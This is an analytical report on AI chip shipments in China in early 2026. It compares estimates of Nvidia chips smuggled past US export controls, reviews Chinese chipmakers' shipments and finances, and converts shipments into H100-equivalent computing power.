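Epoch AI compares its results with two earlier estimates. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist made one for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Aqib Zakaria made the other for ChinaTalk, a publication about Chinese technology and policy. The ranges in brackets are 90% intervals.

| | CNAS | ChinaTalk | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips, 2024 | 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | – | 169,000 (66,000–440,000) |
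| Chips, 2025 | – | 216,000 (123,000–388,000) | 280,000 (110,000–751,000) |
| Chips, total through 2025 | – | 378,000 (191,000–1.01 million) | 466,000 (211,000–1.09 million) |
| H100-equivalents, total through 2025 | – | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) | 663,000 (294,000–1.59 million) |

Epoch AI's total is 23% higher than ChinaTalk's in chips but 47% higher in computing power, because Epoch AI assumes that smugglers handled newer models. It thinks about half of the chips smuggled in 2025 were Blackwells, while ChinaTalk assumed more H100s. The evidence supports Epoch AI's assumption. The Financial Times found that Nvidia's B200, a Blackwell chip, was the most widely available restricted chip in the Chinese market, and the Supermicro indictment also describes B200s.

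The similarity of the three estimates is weak evidence for any of them, because two rely on the third. ChinaTalk projected CNAS's 2024 figure forward, and Epoch AI took its method for counting sellers and several of its inputs from CNAS. If CNAS misjudged how many chips a typical seller sells, all three estimates would share the error.

### What Chinese purchasing records confirm

Public purchasing records list buyers, chips and prices, but they cover very few chips. C4ADS (2026), a Washington nonprofit that investigates sanctions violations, found that Chinese universities and research institutions bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips between July 2025 and January 2026. They paid $1.7 million, or about $30,000 per chip. In trade data for 2023 to 2025, it also found 50 shipments of restricted chips to Hong Kong and mainland China, worth about $13.4 million in total.

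The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, the state institute whose survey of government clouds IDC cites, bought four A100s, according to C4ADS's *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips*. The same document lists a request by Shanghai Maritime University for two A800s and ten RTX 4090 gaming cards. The request is evidence of demand, but the university had not yet awarded a contract, so the chips may never have arrived.

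Costello (2026), in *How the PLA Continued Procuring Nvidia AI Chips After U.S. Export Controls*, analyzed more than 3,800 military and government procurement records for the data company WireScreen. A100, H100, A800 and H800 chips kept appearing in them after each round of US restrictions. The records involve 374 companies, but the published summary doesn't give the number of chips. It also reports that the controls caused friction and shortages for military buyers.

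When reporters asked about similar tenders in 2024, Nvidia said the tenders specified products that were exported and available before the restrictions, and called them "a negligible fraction of the products sold worldwide," according to TechSpot's *Resellers are enabling China to access Nvidia AI chips*. That plausibly explains an A100, which Nvidia sold freely in China until 2022, but it can't explain an H200, which came out after the US had barred exports of chips that powerful to China.

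Northwestern Polytechnical University, which does military research and has been on a US trade blacklist since 2001, bought two H200s in October 2026. It paid 874,700 yuan for the pair, or roughly $65,000 per chip, according to AsiaOne's *Military-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show* (2026), a Reuters story based on 26 procurement and corporate records. The January policy on the H200 didn't lift the separate restrictions on blacklisted buyers. The records contain little information about where the two chips came from. Licensed H200s had been reaching Chinese companies since the summer, so these two may have entered China legally before going to a buyer that wasn't allowed to have them.

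The university had also rented H200s in January, months before the first licensed deliveries. Two seven-month contracts gave its cybersecurity school access to servers with eight H200s each, for about 441,000 yuan per contract. Those chips were either in China without a license or in a data center abroad. Nvidia and the university did not respond to Reuters's questions.

### Confirmed cases and modeled totals

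At the average pace of Epoch AI's estimate for 2025, about 150,000 smuggled chips entered China in the six and a half months that C4ADS examined. The 56 chips C4ADS counted are fewer than one in 2,500 of those. C4ADS counted only chips that public institutions named in documents it could find, and the biggest private buyers don't publish their contracts. C4ADS itself says its findings almost certainly understate the true volume. Its count neither supports nor refutes Epoch AI's estimate, because it could have been the same if the true total were 50,000 or 500,000.

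Court cases fall between the two in scale, but guilty pleas and verdicts cover few of the chips involved. A plea deal in the case that Epoch AI lists as Hao Global covers 1,776 H100s. The Supermicro figures come from an indictment that no court has yet tested. Bloomberg Law's *US Charges Chinese Nationals With Nvidia Chips Export Breach* (2025) reported that US authorities arrested two Chinese nationals in August 2025 on charges of exporting tens of millions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips without licenses.

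The modeled totals are still useful for checking IDC's figures. Epoch AI's estimate of 280,000 smuggled chips in 2025 averages 140,000 per half-year, with a half-year range of 55,000 to 375,000. If smuggling continued at that rate in the first half of 2026, it would equal about 21% of IDC's Nvidia total of 678,000. A mix with 458,000 smuggled data-center chips would exceed the top of Epoch AI's range, while one with 268,000 would fall within it but be almost double the middle figure. Gaming and workstation cards therefore probably make up more of IDC's count than smuggled chips do.

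Those 140,000 chips could also change which company led the market. If IDC counted all of them, removing them would put Huawei ahead of Nvidia, 31% to 29%. If IDC missed them all, adding them would raise Nvidia's share to 38% and reduce Huawei's to 27%.

The smuggling rate in 2026 could have been quite different. Epoch AI thinks the disruption of several large operations may have reduced it. But demand for smuggled chips may have stayed high, because Chinese companies were short of computing power and legal H200s had barely begun to arrive by July.

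### Jensen Huang's Senate testimony

Nvidia long denied that anyone was smuggling its most advanced chips into China. On December 3, 2026, its CEO, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." This was his first public acknowledgment of the smuggling, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026).

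Accounts of the hearing don't include an estimate of how many chips were smuggled. Huang said that Nvidia had complied with US export law and had not knowingly diverted anything. He said the smuggling happens well beyond the computer makers that buy from Nvidia, with "our customers' customers' customer," as quoted in The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026).

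If Nvidia can't track where its chips end up, it can't give IDC a reliable figure for smuggled chips. IDC would then depend on Chinese server makers, dealers and users for that part of its count, and they have reason to disclose little.

Senators also asked about Megaspeed. NPR reported that Huang had learned in 2024 that the US government was investigating the company. He first became aware in 2025 that it might be diverting chips, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling* (2026). Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025, after Megaspeed prevented Nvidia from inspecting some equipment. Huang said Nvidia had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips but was still investigating. The Justice Department is also investigating. He added that computers often sit in a data center for weeks or months before anyone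 installs them, which could explain part of the 50,000-chip gap.

The US government put Megaspeed and six other entities on its trade blacklist on November 23, citing a "significant risk" that they were or would become involved in diverting chips, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026). Officials can list a company on that basis without proving that it diverted chips. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

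### Chips that Chinese companies use outside China

A Chinese company can also use Nvidia chips without bringing them into China. It can rent them from a foreign data center and send its data and programs over the internet, or it can own a company abroad that buys them. In *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026), the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, raises smuggling and remote access as separate problems in his opening statement.

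IDC's count leaves these chips out because it covers only shipments to data centers in China. A server in Malaysia counts toward Malaysia's market even if all its users are in Beijing. Epoch AI also excludes these chips because they weren't smuggled into China. Nvidia therefore supplies a larger share of the computing power that Chinese companies use than either set of figures suggests.

The Wall Street Journal found that INF Tech, a Shanghai startup that develops AI for finance and health, gained access to about 2,300 Blackwell GPUs in Jakarta through an Indonesian company that operated them. Lawyers considered this arrangement legal at the time, according to Tom's Hardware.

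The servers for INF Tech came from Aivres, a California company that builds machines with Nvidia chips. Its exports to Southeast Asia totaled at least $5.6 billion from April 2024 to February 2026. Computers with Blackwell chips made up more than $3 billion of that, according to a New York Times analysis that Asia Times summarized. These computers ultimately served Chinese customers.

At $34,000 to $50,000 per chip, $3 billion would buy 60,000 to 88,000 Blackwells. (The lower price is the average for Megaspeed's imports, and the higher one allows for Blackwells costing more than older chips.) Even if all of them had arrived in one half-year and IDC had counted them as sales in China, Nvidia's share would have risen from 34% to no more than 37%. Their computing power is more significant. A B200 has about 2.3 times the processing performance of an H100, so these chips would equal roughly 140,000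 to 200,000 H100s, and Aivres is only one supplier. But this figure can't be added to Epoch AI's total, because Megaspeed was one of the customers for the Aivres servers and some of its chips may be among the 50,000 that Epoch AI treats as possibly smuggled.

In November 2026, CBS News' *2 California companies are buying Nvidia's most advanced chips* identified Aivres and RiCloud AI as Nvidia customers with Chinese owners. Aivres, once called Inspur like its Chinese parent, changed its name after the US blacklisted Inspur companies in China in March 2023. Aivres itself is not on the blacklist. RiCloud AI, whose parent has its headquarters in Shenzhen, agreed in 2026 to lease 300 servers with Nvidia's B300 chips for $120 million to a Taiwan-based company known mainly for importing whisky.

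The findings concern ownership and do not establish that any of these chips went to China. ChinaTechNews.com's *based firms with Chinese owners buying advanced Nvidia's most advanced chips* (2026) reports that the US government has not accused RiCloud or its parent of wrongdoing, and that Nvidia did not answer CBS's questions about its background checks. Nvidia's filings classify its sales to RiCloud as American, so they wouldn't appear in its China revenue. A second CBS report, *Nvidia "core" partner is part-owned by China, has links to its military*, found that the Chinese government partly owns one of Nvidia's main partners in Southeast Asia.

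US law treated buying and renting restricted chips differently. According to Quartz (2026), the 2023 license requirement for Chinese-owned buyers applies only outside the United States. It therefore doesn't cover a sale in California. Renting chips from a foreign owner was generally legal until the remote-access rule of November 19, 2026.

Chinese companies expected the change. A week earlier, some were contacting data centers abroad to reserve Nvidia capacity, and a major Chinese cloud provider had discussed doing the same, three people told Reuters (*Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity*, The Business Times, 2026). After the rule took effect, Nvidia reportedly told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia (*Nvidia Halts AI Server Shipments To 4 South-East Asian Countries*, Free Press Journal). If US officials refuse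 licenses for the data centers that Chinese companies already rent, those companies will have to move much of the computing they do there to chips inside China. IDC would include any new chips they buy for this in its figures for China's market.

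## Chinese AI chipmakers other than Huawei

Chinese companies other than Huawei shipped about 680,000 AI accelerators in the first half of 2026, assuming AMD kept selling at its 2025 pace. That is as many as Nvidia shipped, but none of these companies had more than 7% of the market. T-Head, the largest, shipped fewer than a quarter as many chips as Huawei.

T-Head and Kunlunxin first supply the data centers of their parents, Alibaba and Baidu. Cambricon, Hygon and Moore Threads have no internet company as a parent, so they have to find outside buyers. These three also publish far more about their business because they are listed in Shanghai and report results every quarter. T-Head and Kunlunxin have applied confidentially for Hong Kong listings and have not released accounts.

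### T-Head

T-Head, which Alibaba wholly owns, shipped 133,000 accelerators in the first half of 2026. It filed its Hong Kong listing application on September 11, according to TechNode's *Alibaba discloses Hong Kong IPO filing for chip unit T-Head* (2026). The exchange has let Alibaba proceed with the spin-off but has not yet approved the listing. Alibaba expects to keep control of T-Head after it lists.

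Alibaba's cloud business is the main customer for T-Head's Zhenwu chips, which IDC classes as non-GPU, and plans to rely more on them, according to ServerNews' *Alibaba Cloud намерена всё больше полагаться на ИИ-чипы собственной разработки* (2026). Cao (2026) reported in *Alibaba chip unit T-Head triples capital amid AI hardware bet* that T-Head tripled its capital in June, its first injection of money in more than three years.

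In July Alibaba's public cloud began renting out Zhenwu "supernodes", racks of chips linked closely enough to work as one large machine. Wang (2026) reports in *Alibaba open-sources AI chip software, launches Zhenwu cloud supernode service* that T-Head released the chips' software as open source at the same time. A company that rents a supernode has chosen a T-Head chip, but shipment counts would record only the delivery to Alibaba.

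T-Head's next chip, the V900, is for both training and inference. T-Head says it is about three times as fast as its predecessor, the M890, and will enter mass production and go on sale in the first quarter of 2027 (Zhang, *Chinese company unveils new-generation AI chip*, 2026). Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, had said in August that the "second-generation" T-Head chip would start production in the second half of 2026 (TechNode, *Alibaba expects second-generation T-Head chip to tape out and enter production*, 2026). If Wu meant the V900, either volume production has slipped slightly or the first batches will be small. In either case, first-half shipments did not include the V900.

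### Cambricon

Beijing-based Cambricon shipped 90,000 to 100,000 accelerators in the first half of 2026. It sells its Siyuan chips mainly to large internet and financial companies. Its revenue for the half-year was 5.996 billion yuan ($888 million), up 108% from a year earlier, and its net profit was 2.311 billion yuan, up 123%, according to Global Times' *China's 'Nvidia alternative' Moore Threads posts 147.42% growth in H1 revenue* (2026).

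Cambricon's third-quarter revenue of 3.53 billion yuan and profit of 1.40 billion yuan were its highest for any quarter since it went public in 2020, according to Yicai Global's *Cambricon Announces Record Third-Quarter Results Amid AI Boom* (2026). Quarter-on-quarter revenue growth rose from 7.8% in the second quarter to 13.5% in the third, while profit growth fell from 28.1% to 8.2%, according to 郑 (2026), in *寒武纪前三季度营收净利润双双翻倍，营收95亿元、存货116亿元*. The 中国证券报 newspaper article *国产AI芯片龙头，业绩同比增长147%，存货超百亿元* (2026) describes quarter-on-quarter growth as slowing, but this is true only of profit.

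Cambricon's inventory grew faster than its sales, from 4.94 billion yuan at the start of the year to 11.67 billion at the end of September (李, 2026, *AI芯片需求持续释放，寒武纪Q3营收同比增长104.47%，净利润增147.74%*). The September figure exceeded revenue for the first nine months, even though companies value inventory at no more than its cost. Prepayments, mostly to suppliers, quadrupled to 3.04 billion yuan. 中国证券报 interprets both increases as an effort to secure suppliers' capacity.

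Customers have paid for very little of this stock in advance. Cambricon's contract liabilities, which are mostly payments for goods it hasn't delivered yet, were only 141 million yuan. The company will probably find buyers in a shortage, but if demand moved to other chips, it would have to write down the inventory, as Nvidia did with its H20s in 2025.

Cambricon aims for total revenue of at least 100 billion yuan from 2026 to 2028, which would require much faster growth. If fourth-quarter revenue matches the third quarter's, its 2026 revenue will be about 13 billion yuan. It would then need to average more than 43 billion yuan a year in 2027 and 2028, over three times the 2026 figure.

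### Kunlunxin

IDC's figures imply that Kunlunxin shipped between 70,000 and 90,000 accelerators, all of them non-GPU chips. Baidu owned 57.67% of Kunlunxin in May, according to *昆仑芯*, DoNews' news page about the company.

Kunlunxin appears to sell more chips outside its group than T-Head does. DoNews lists Tencent as a customer and mentions a billion-yuan order from China Mobile, a state-owned telecom operator. Baidu told analysts in August that Kunlunxin had delivered several clusters of about 10,000 P800 chips each since the start of 2025. Its customers included internet, financial, energy and manufacturing companies, and deliveries ranged from a few dozen cards to tens of thousands, according to 钛媒体's *百度高管回应昆仑芯上市进展*. Baidu did not say how many Kunlunxin chips it used itself.

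Press reports put Kunlunxin's revenue at more than 1 billion yuan in 2024 and more than 2 billion in 2025. Dividing 2 billion yuan by the 116,000 cards IDC counted for 2025 gives about 17,000 yuan ($2,500) per card, roughly a quarter of what Cambricon earned per accelerator in early 2026. The figure may be low because the 2025 revenue report dates from mid-December, and "more than 2 billion" could be well below the final total. Many of the cards may also have been cheap ones, or Baidu may pay its subsidiary less than an outside customer would.

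Baidu can gain from Kunlunxin even if the unit sells it chips at a low price and earns little, because the chips can make Baidu's cloud business cheaper to run. Robin Li, Baidu's co-founder, said in November that having its own chips let the company fit chips, cloud services, models and applications together and steadily reduce costs.

Kunlunxin's planned listing could complicate the sales figures further. In June, The Information reported that the company wanted a valuation of $50 billion and had asked investors to buy chips worth three to seven times as much as the shares they planned to buy. Reuters could not immediately verify the report, according to The Straits Times' *Baidu’s AI chip unit Kunlunxin targets $64.6 billion Hong Kong IPO* (2026), whose headline gives the valuation in Singapore dollars.

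Under those terms, an investor who wanted $10 million of shares would have to buy $30 million to $70 million of chips. If Kunlunxin sold 2% of the company for $1 billion, the investors would have to order $3 billion to $7 billion of chips. That is at least ten times the revenue reported for 2025, so if the report is right, the condition probably applied to only a few investors. Some future shipments could still reflect demand for Kunlunxin's shares as well as for its chips.

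Baidu denied in November that the listing had been delayed. It said the rules for confidential filings prevented it from disclosing important information, including progress toward the listing (可, 2026, *昆仑芯IPO推迟？百度回应*).

### Hygon

Hygon shipped about 50,000 to 70,000 accelerators, judging by its 3% share. Its largest shareholder has long been the server maker Sugon. Its reported revenue includes server CPUs as well as accelerators.

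Hygon's revenue was 14.96 billion yuan in the first nine months of 2026, including 5.86 billion in the third quarter, according to China Securities Journal (中国证券报). First-half revenue was therefore 9.10 billion yuan, about 67% more than a year earlier, and net profit was 1.80 billion. If Hygon's accelerators sold for as much as Cambricon's on average, they would have brought in between a third and a half of that revenue, and CPUs and other products would have supplied the rest. Hygon's total revenue therefore can't be used to estimate its shipments of AI chips.

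### Moore Threads

Moore Threads probably shipped between 50,000 and 70,000 accelerators. It has traded on Shanghai's STAR Market, a board for technology companies, since December 2025 and also plans to list in Hong Kong. Its main AI product is the MTT S5000, a GPU that it also sells as part of complete computing clusters called Kuae. Data centers in Beijing, Wuxi and Hangzhou use these clusters, according to Global Times.

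Moore Threads' first-half revenue rose 147% to 1.736 billion yuan, more than in all of 2025, and its net loss shrank by 96%. Gross profit grew more slowly, to 989 million yuan, so the gross margin fell from about 69% to 57%. This may be partly because the company sells whole clusters, which contain many parts it has to buy from other companies and can't mark up as much as its own chips.

### MetaX, Biren, Enflame and Iluvatar CoreX

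MetaX, also listed in Shanghai, said that it had begun selling its new C600 GPU in volume. Its forecasts for the first nine months and the third quarter imply first-half revenue of 1.32 billion yuan, up about 45%, and a first-half profit of about 612 million yuan. For the third quarter, 郑 calculates a result between a loss of 25 million yuan and a profit of 105 million yuan, on revenue at least 60% higher than in the second quarter. A one-off gain in the first half would explain the drop in profit better than a sudden collapse in the chip business.

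Enflame's first-quarter revenue was almost 16 times that of a year earlier. It forecast first-half revenue of 3.6 to 3.9 times that of the first half of 2025, or about as much as in all of 2025. The growth rates differ so much because a small company's sales can depend on when it delivers a few large orders.

Biren, which is listed in Hong Kong, tripled its revenue in 2025, according to Global Times. Iluvatar CoreX shipped slightly fewer cards than MetaX that year, by IDC's count.

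The two Chinese vendors whose shipments did not increase in IDC's count have not been named. Cambricon, Moore Threads, MetaX and Enflame are unlikely to be among them because their revenue grew, although a company can earn more while shipping fewer chips if its prices rise. Kunlunxin is also unlikely, because for its shipments not to have increased, it would have had to ship at least 60% of its 2025 total in the first half of 2025.

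### The pace compared with 2025

The table compares each company's first-half shipments with half its 2025 total. The 2025 totals come from the IDC figures in The Decoder's *Chinese chipmakers now control 41 percent of China's AI accelerator market*, with Hygon's calculated from its share. An asterisk marks a calculated figure.

| | Half of 2025 shipments* | First half of 2026 | Difference* |
|---|---|---|---|
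| Huawei | 406,000 | 572,000 | +41% |
| T-Head | 132,500 | 133,000 | 0% |
| Cambricon | 58,000 | 90,000 to 100,000* | +55% to +72% |
| Kunlunxin | 58,000 | 70,000 to 90,000* | +21% to +55% |
| Hygon | about 40,000 | 50,000 to 70,000* | +25% to +75% |

T-Head is the only one of the five whose pace of shipments did not increase, though it may still have shipped more than a year earlier. If it shipped 100,000 chips in the first half of 2025, it shipped 165,000 in the second, so its 133,000 in the first half of 2026 would be up 33% from a year earlier but down 19% from the previous half-year. Alibaba may have slowed its purchases while it waited for a new chip, or T-Head's manufacturers may have been unable to supply more.

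Cambricon clearly grew faster than Huawei by this measure. Rounding makes the totals for Kunlunxin and Hygon too uncertain to show whether they grew faster or slower than Huawei.

### Whether deliveries to a parent belong in a market

When Alibaba installs chips from its subsidiary T-Head in its own data centers, Nvidia and Huawei may not have been able to compete for the order, and Alibaba and T-Head can set any price that suits the group. An independent chipmaker's sales are much clearer evidence of how competitive its chips are, because outside buyers can choose a rival's product or refuse the price.

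Alibaba would probably have needed another company's chips if T-Head, its chip unit, had not supplied them, so a count that left out T-Head would understate how much of China's new AI hardware is Chinese. IDC's total is a good measure of which companies' chips went into Chinese data centers, but a poorer measure of which chips buyers would choose in open competition.

Removing every T-Head and Kunlunxin chip from the count raises Nvidia's share from 34% to about 38% and Huawei's from 28% to about 32%, which leaves the gap between them almost unchanged. This removes too many chips, because Kunlunxin also sells to outside customers. Huawei also uses Ascend chips in its own cloud business, and removing those would widen Nvidia's lead.

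TrendForce expects Chinese chip suppliers, led by Huawei and Cambricon, to have 56% of China's AI server market in 2026, up from 46% in 2025. It expects chips designed by internet companies to have 23%, up from 20% (Deng, 2026, *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China’s AI chip market*). Foreign companies' share would fall from 34% to 21%.

These percentages can't be combined with IDC's, because IDC put the 2025 foreign share at 59%. The split among Chinese companies is easier to compare.

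| Internet companies' share of all Chinese chips* | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| TrendForce | 30% | 29% (forecast) |
| IDC, counting T-Head and Kunlunxin | 23% | 16% to 18% (first half) |

TrendForce expects the internet companies' chips to grow about as fast as everyone else's, but in IDC's figures they fell behind in the first half. Both could be right if T-Head and Kunlunxin deliver many more chips late in the year, or if TrendForce includes internet companies' chips that IDC's published figures don't list separately.

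### Ranking the companies by revenue

Ranking the companies by revenue gives a very different order. The table uses first-half figures, and an asterisk again marks a calculated one.

| | Accelerators shipped | Revenue, billion yuan | Change from a year earlier | Net profit, billion yuan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T-Head | 133,000 | not published | not published | not published |
| Cambricon | 90,000 to 100,000* | 6.00 | +108% | 2.31 |
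| Kunlunxin | 70,000 to 90,000* | not published | not published | not published |
| Hygon, including CPUs | 50,000 to 70,000* | 9.10* | +67%* | 1.80* |
| Moore Threads | 50,000 to 70,000* | 1.74 | +147% | small loss |
| MetaX | fewer than 50,000* | 1.32* | +45%* | 0.61* |

Hygon comes first because of its CPUs. Cambricon and Moore Threads are a fairer comparison because both get most of their revenue from AI products. Cambricon shipped at most twice as many accelerators as Moore Threads but had three and a half times the revenue. That works out to revenue of 60,000 to 67,000 yuan ($8,900 to $9,900) per accelerator for Cambricon and 25,000 to 35,000 yuan for Moore Threads. The gap in chip prices may be wider, because Moore Threads' revenue also includes the other equipment in its clusters and its graphics cards for PCs.

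### What company accounts add to IDC's count

Dividing revenue by shipments can reveal a badly wrong shipment estimate. If Cambricon had shipped only 20,000 accelerators, each would have brought in 300,000 yuan ($44,000), more than many of Nvidia's best chips cost. At 500,000 accelerators, the figure would have been 12,000 yuan, about the price of a gaming card. IDC's shipment figure implies a believable price between these extremes. Because Cambricon's prices vary by product and customer, this check can't distinguish 80,000 chips from 110,000.

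Cambricon's net profit was 39% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. 寒武纪's third-quarter report, *2026年第三季度报告* (2026), lists 123 million yuan of government subsidies among its one-off items for those months, equal to 3% of net profit. This figure excludes subsidies linked to the company's normal business, so total state support could be larger. State-backed customers may help Cambricon much more than subsidies do, but their orders appear in the accounts as ordinary sales.

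Most of these figures are unaudited. Chinese companies must have their annual accounts audited, but half-year reports usually don't need an audit. Cambricon marks its third-quarter statements as unaudited, though its directors still accept legal liability for anything false or misleading in the report. Neither IDC's analysts nor the vendors that privately give them figures have a comparable duty.

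T-Head shipped the most chips of any company in this group, but its total is one of the hardest to check because Alibaba doesn't publish separate revenue for it. Hong Kong's listing rules require a prospectus with several years of audited results and details of significant business with a controlling shareholder. If T-Head and Kunlunxin go public there, investors will be able to see how much of their revenue comes from Alibaba and Baidu, and analysts will have a much better basis for estimating how many chips they sell to other customers.

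## How much computing power the shipped chips provide

Under mid-range assumptions, the 678,000 Nvidia accelerators that IDC counted in the first half of 2026 provide about 390,000 H100-equivalents, and Huawei's 572,000 provide about 330,000. Nvidia's lead is therefore about as large in computing power as in units. But Huawei would be ahead in computing power if IDC's Nvidia figure includes fewer than about 100,000 smuggled data-center chips.

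### What the chips can do on paper

Huawei's product pages give speeds for whole machines, and the speed per chip varies. Huawei says a server with eight Ascend 950DTs performs 6,430 trillion 8-bit operations a second, or 804 trillion per chip, and a cabinet with 64 of them performs 58,800 trillion, or 919 trillion per chip. It sells the chip in several speed grades, and the fastest reaches 1,034 trillion.

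Epoch AI collected the table's figures for older Ascend chips and Cambricon's Siyuan 590 from analysts and press reports. The T-Head speed is inferred from ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, which converts 470,000 T-Head chips into 70,500 H100-equivalents. The H200's memory figures come from SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference*. An asterisk marks a calculated figure, and a dash marks missing data.

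| | 8-bit operations per second, trillions | H100-equivalents* | Memory, GB | Memory speed, TB per second | Power, watts | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910B | 560–800 | 0.34 | 64 | – | – | analysts |
| Ascend 910C | about 1,560* | 0.79 | 128 | 3.2* | – | analysts |
| Ascend 950PR | 804–919 | 0.41–0.46 | 112–128 | 1.4–1.6 | 600 | Huawei's claims |
| Ascend 950DT | 804–1,034 | 0.41–0.52 | 96 or 144 | 4.0 | – | Huawei's claims |
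| T-Head Zhenwu | about 300* | 0.15 | – | – | – | analyst |
| Cambricon Siyuan 590 | 512 | 0.26 | 80 | – | – | press reports |
| Nvidia H20 | 296 | 0.15 | 96 | 4.0 | about 400* | Nvidia's claims |
| Nvidia H200 | 1,979 | 1.00 | 141 | 4.8 | 600 (card version) | Nvidia's claims |
| Nvidia B300 | about 4,500 | 2.3 | about 280 | 8.0 | up to 1,400 | Nvidia's claims |

The 600-watt figure for the 950PR is the power draw of the Atlas 350, the card Huawei builds around it. That is about 1.5 times what an H20 draws, according to a Chinese report cited by TrendForce, so the H20 draws about 400 watts. An H200 card also draws 600 watts, according to TechRadar's *Huawei Ascend 950 vs Nvidia H200 vs AMD MI300 Instinct*, and is at least twice as fast as the Atlas 350.

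Huawei's newest chip, the 950, is slower at 8 bits than the one before it. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei shrank the two pieces of silicon that do the arithmetic from about 665 to about 400 square millimeters each, probably because smaller pieces are less likely to contain a defect. The 950 makes up some of the loss with a 4-bit format, in which it performs 2,000 trillion operations a second, though not every model works well with such short numbers. Nvidia's B300 performs 13,500 trillion operations a second at 4 bits, which makes it almost seven times as fast as the 950, compared with about four and a half times as fast at 8 bits.

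Cambricon's figure of 0.26 H100-equivalents per chip is uncertain. Other reports put the Siyuan 590's 16-bit speed at 345 trillion operations per second. If the chip runs twice as fast at 8 bits, it is worth 0.35 H100-equivalents. T-Head's figure of 0.15 may not apply to its newer chips.

### Converting Huawei's 572,000 chips

IDC didn't say which Ascend chips it counted. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make about 750,000 950PRs and 430,000 910Cs in 2026, plus 320,000 950DTs, which weren't due until late in the year. The middle estimate here assumes that Huawei shipped no 950DTs or 910Bs in the first half, and that it shipped 950PRs and 910Cs in the same proportion as in Epoch AI's yearly figures. That gives 364,000 950PRs and 208,000 910Cs.

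The conversion then takes three steps:

1. The 910C has no 8-bit floating-point mode, so Epoch AI compares 16-bit speeds. The 910C performs 780 trillion operations a second and the H100 performs 989 trillion, so one 910C is 780 ÷ 989 = 0.79 H100-equivalents.
2. The faster version of the 950PR performs 919 trillion 8-bit operations a second and the H100 performs 1,979 trillion, so one 950PR is 919 ÷ 1,979 = 0.46.
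3. The 910Cs provide 208,000 × 0.79, or about 164,000 H100-equivalents, and the 950PRs provide 364,000 × 0.46, or about 167,000. Together that is about 330,000.

The total would be 450,000 if every chip had been a 910C and 260,000 if every chip had been a 950PR. The second case is unlikely because the Atlas 350 only went on sale on March 20. Using Epoch AI's rounder figure for the 950PR's speed, or the speed of the slower version, changes the middle estimate by only about 20,000.

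The total number of chips is less uncertain than the mix of models. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei produced 800,000 Ascends in 2025, and IDC counted 812,000. Each 910C package contains two processors, so IDC's figure would have been far higher if it had counted processors.

### Converting Nvidia's 678,000 chips

For Nvidia, the type of chip matters more, because the products that IDC may have counted range from 0.15 to more than 2 H100-equivalents. The estimates below use these assumptions:

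- A gaming or workstation card is worth 0.30, the value for an RTX 5090 D.
- IDC counted 70,000 licensed chips, nearly all of them H20s, worth 0.15 each.
- A smuggled chip is worth 1.7, the average in the 2025 estimate by Epoch AI.

| | Few smuggled chips | Middle | Many smuggled chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaming and workstation cards | 560,000 | 468,000 | 340,000 |
| Licensed chips | 70,000 | 70,000 | 70,000 |
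| Smuggled data-center chips | 48,000 | 140,000 | 268,000 |
| Total H100-equivalents | 260,000 | 390,000 | 570,000 |

The middle column assumes that smuggling continued at the pace Epoch AI estimated for 2025 and that IDC found all of it. Whether Nvidia or Huawei ranks first depends on which of their totals are compared.

| | Huawei: all 950PR (260,000) | Huawei: middle (330,000) | Huawei: all 910C (450,000) |
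|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia: few smuggled chips (260,000) | level | Huawei leads by 27% | Huawei leads by 73% |
| Nvidia: middle (390,000) | Nvidia leads by 50% | Nvidia leads by 18% | Huawei leads by 15% |
| Nvidia: many smuggled chips (570,000) | Nvidia leads by 119% | Nvidia leads by 73% | Nvidia leads by 27% |

In the middle case, smuggled chips are 21% of Nvidia's units but about 60% of its computing power. Without them, Nvidia's total would be about 150,000 H100-equivalents, less than half of Huawei's. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), which also leaves out smuggled chips, found in April that Huawei had overtaken Nvidia as the main source of AI computing power in China, measured by rated speed.

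The smaller Chinese companies' share of computing power was much lower than their share of chips shipped. At ChinaTalk's rates, T-Head's 133,000 chips come to 20,000 H100-equivalents, and Kunlunxin and Hygon each provided about 10,000. Cambricon's 90,000 to 100,000 chips come to about 25,000, so it probably provided more computing power than T-Head. Together the four shipped almost two-thirds as many chips as Huawei but provided about a fifth as much computing power.

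### Peak speed and useful speed

Memory, software and the links to other chips keep every chip below its peak speed, but some chips fall much further short than others.

The 950PR has three times as many H100-equivalents as the H20, but it can take longer to answer a prompt because its memory is slower. For a model with 80 billion one-byte weights, reading one user's 1,000-token prompt would take about 160 trillion operations, or 0.17 seconds on a 950PR and 0.54 seconds on an H20. To write a 500-token answer, the chip must then fetch the weights from memory for each token, which takes 50 milliseconds on the 950PR and 20 on the H20. The whole job would take about 25 seconds on the 950PR and 10.5 on the H20. Serving many users at once would narrow the gap.

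Huawei designed the 950PR for processing prompts and gave the 950DT the faster memory needed for generating answers. The H200 improves on the H100 only in memory, but it runs one widely used model up to 1.9 times as fast, according to Wing's *Why the Best GPU Doesn't Always Win*.

Nvidia compares better with Huawei on memory speed than on arithmetic. In the middle case, Nvidia's chips have the combined memory speed of about 570,000 H100s, at 3.35 terabytes a second each, while Huawei's chips match about 370,000. Nvidia's lead is more than 50% on memory speed, compared with 18% on arithmetic.

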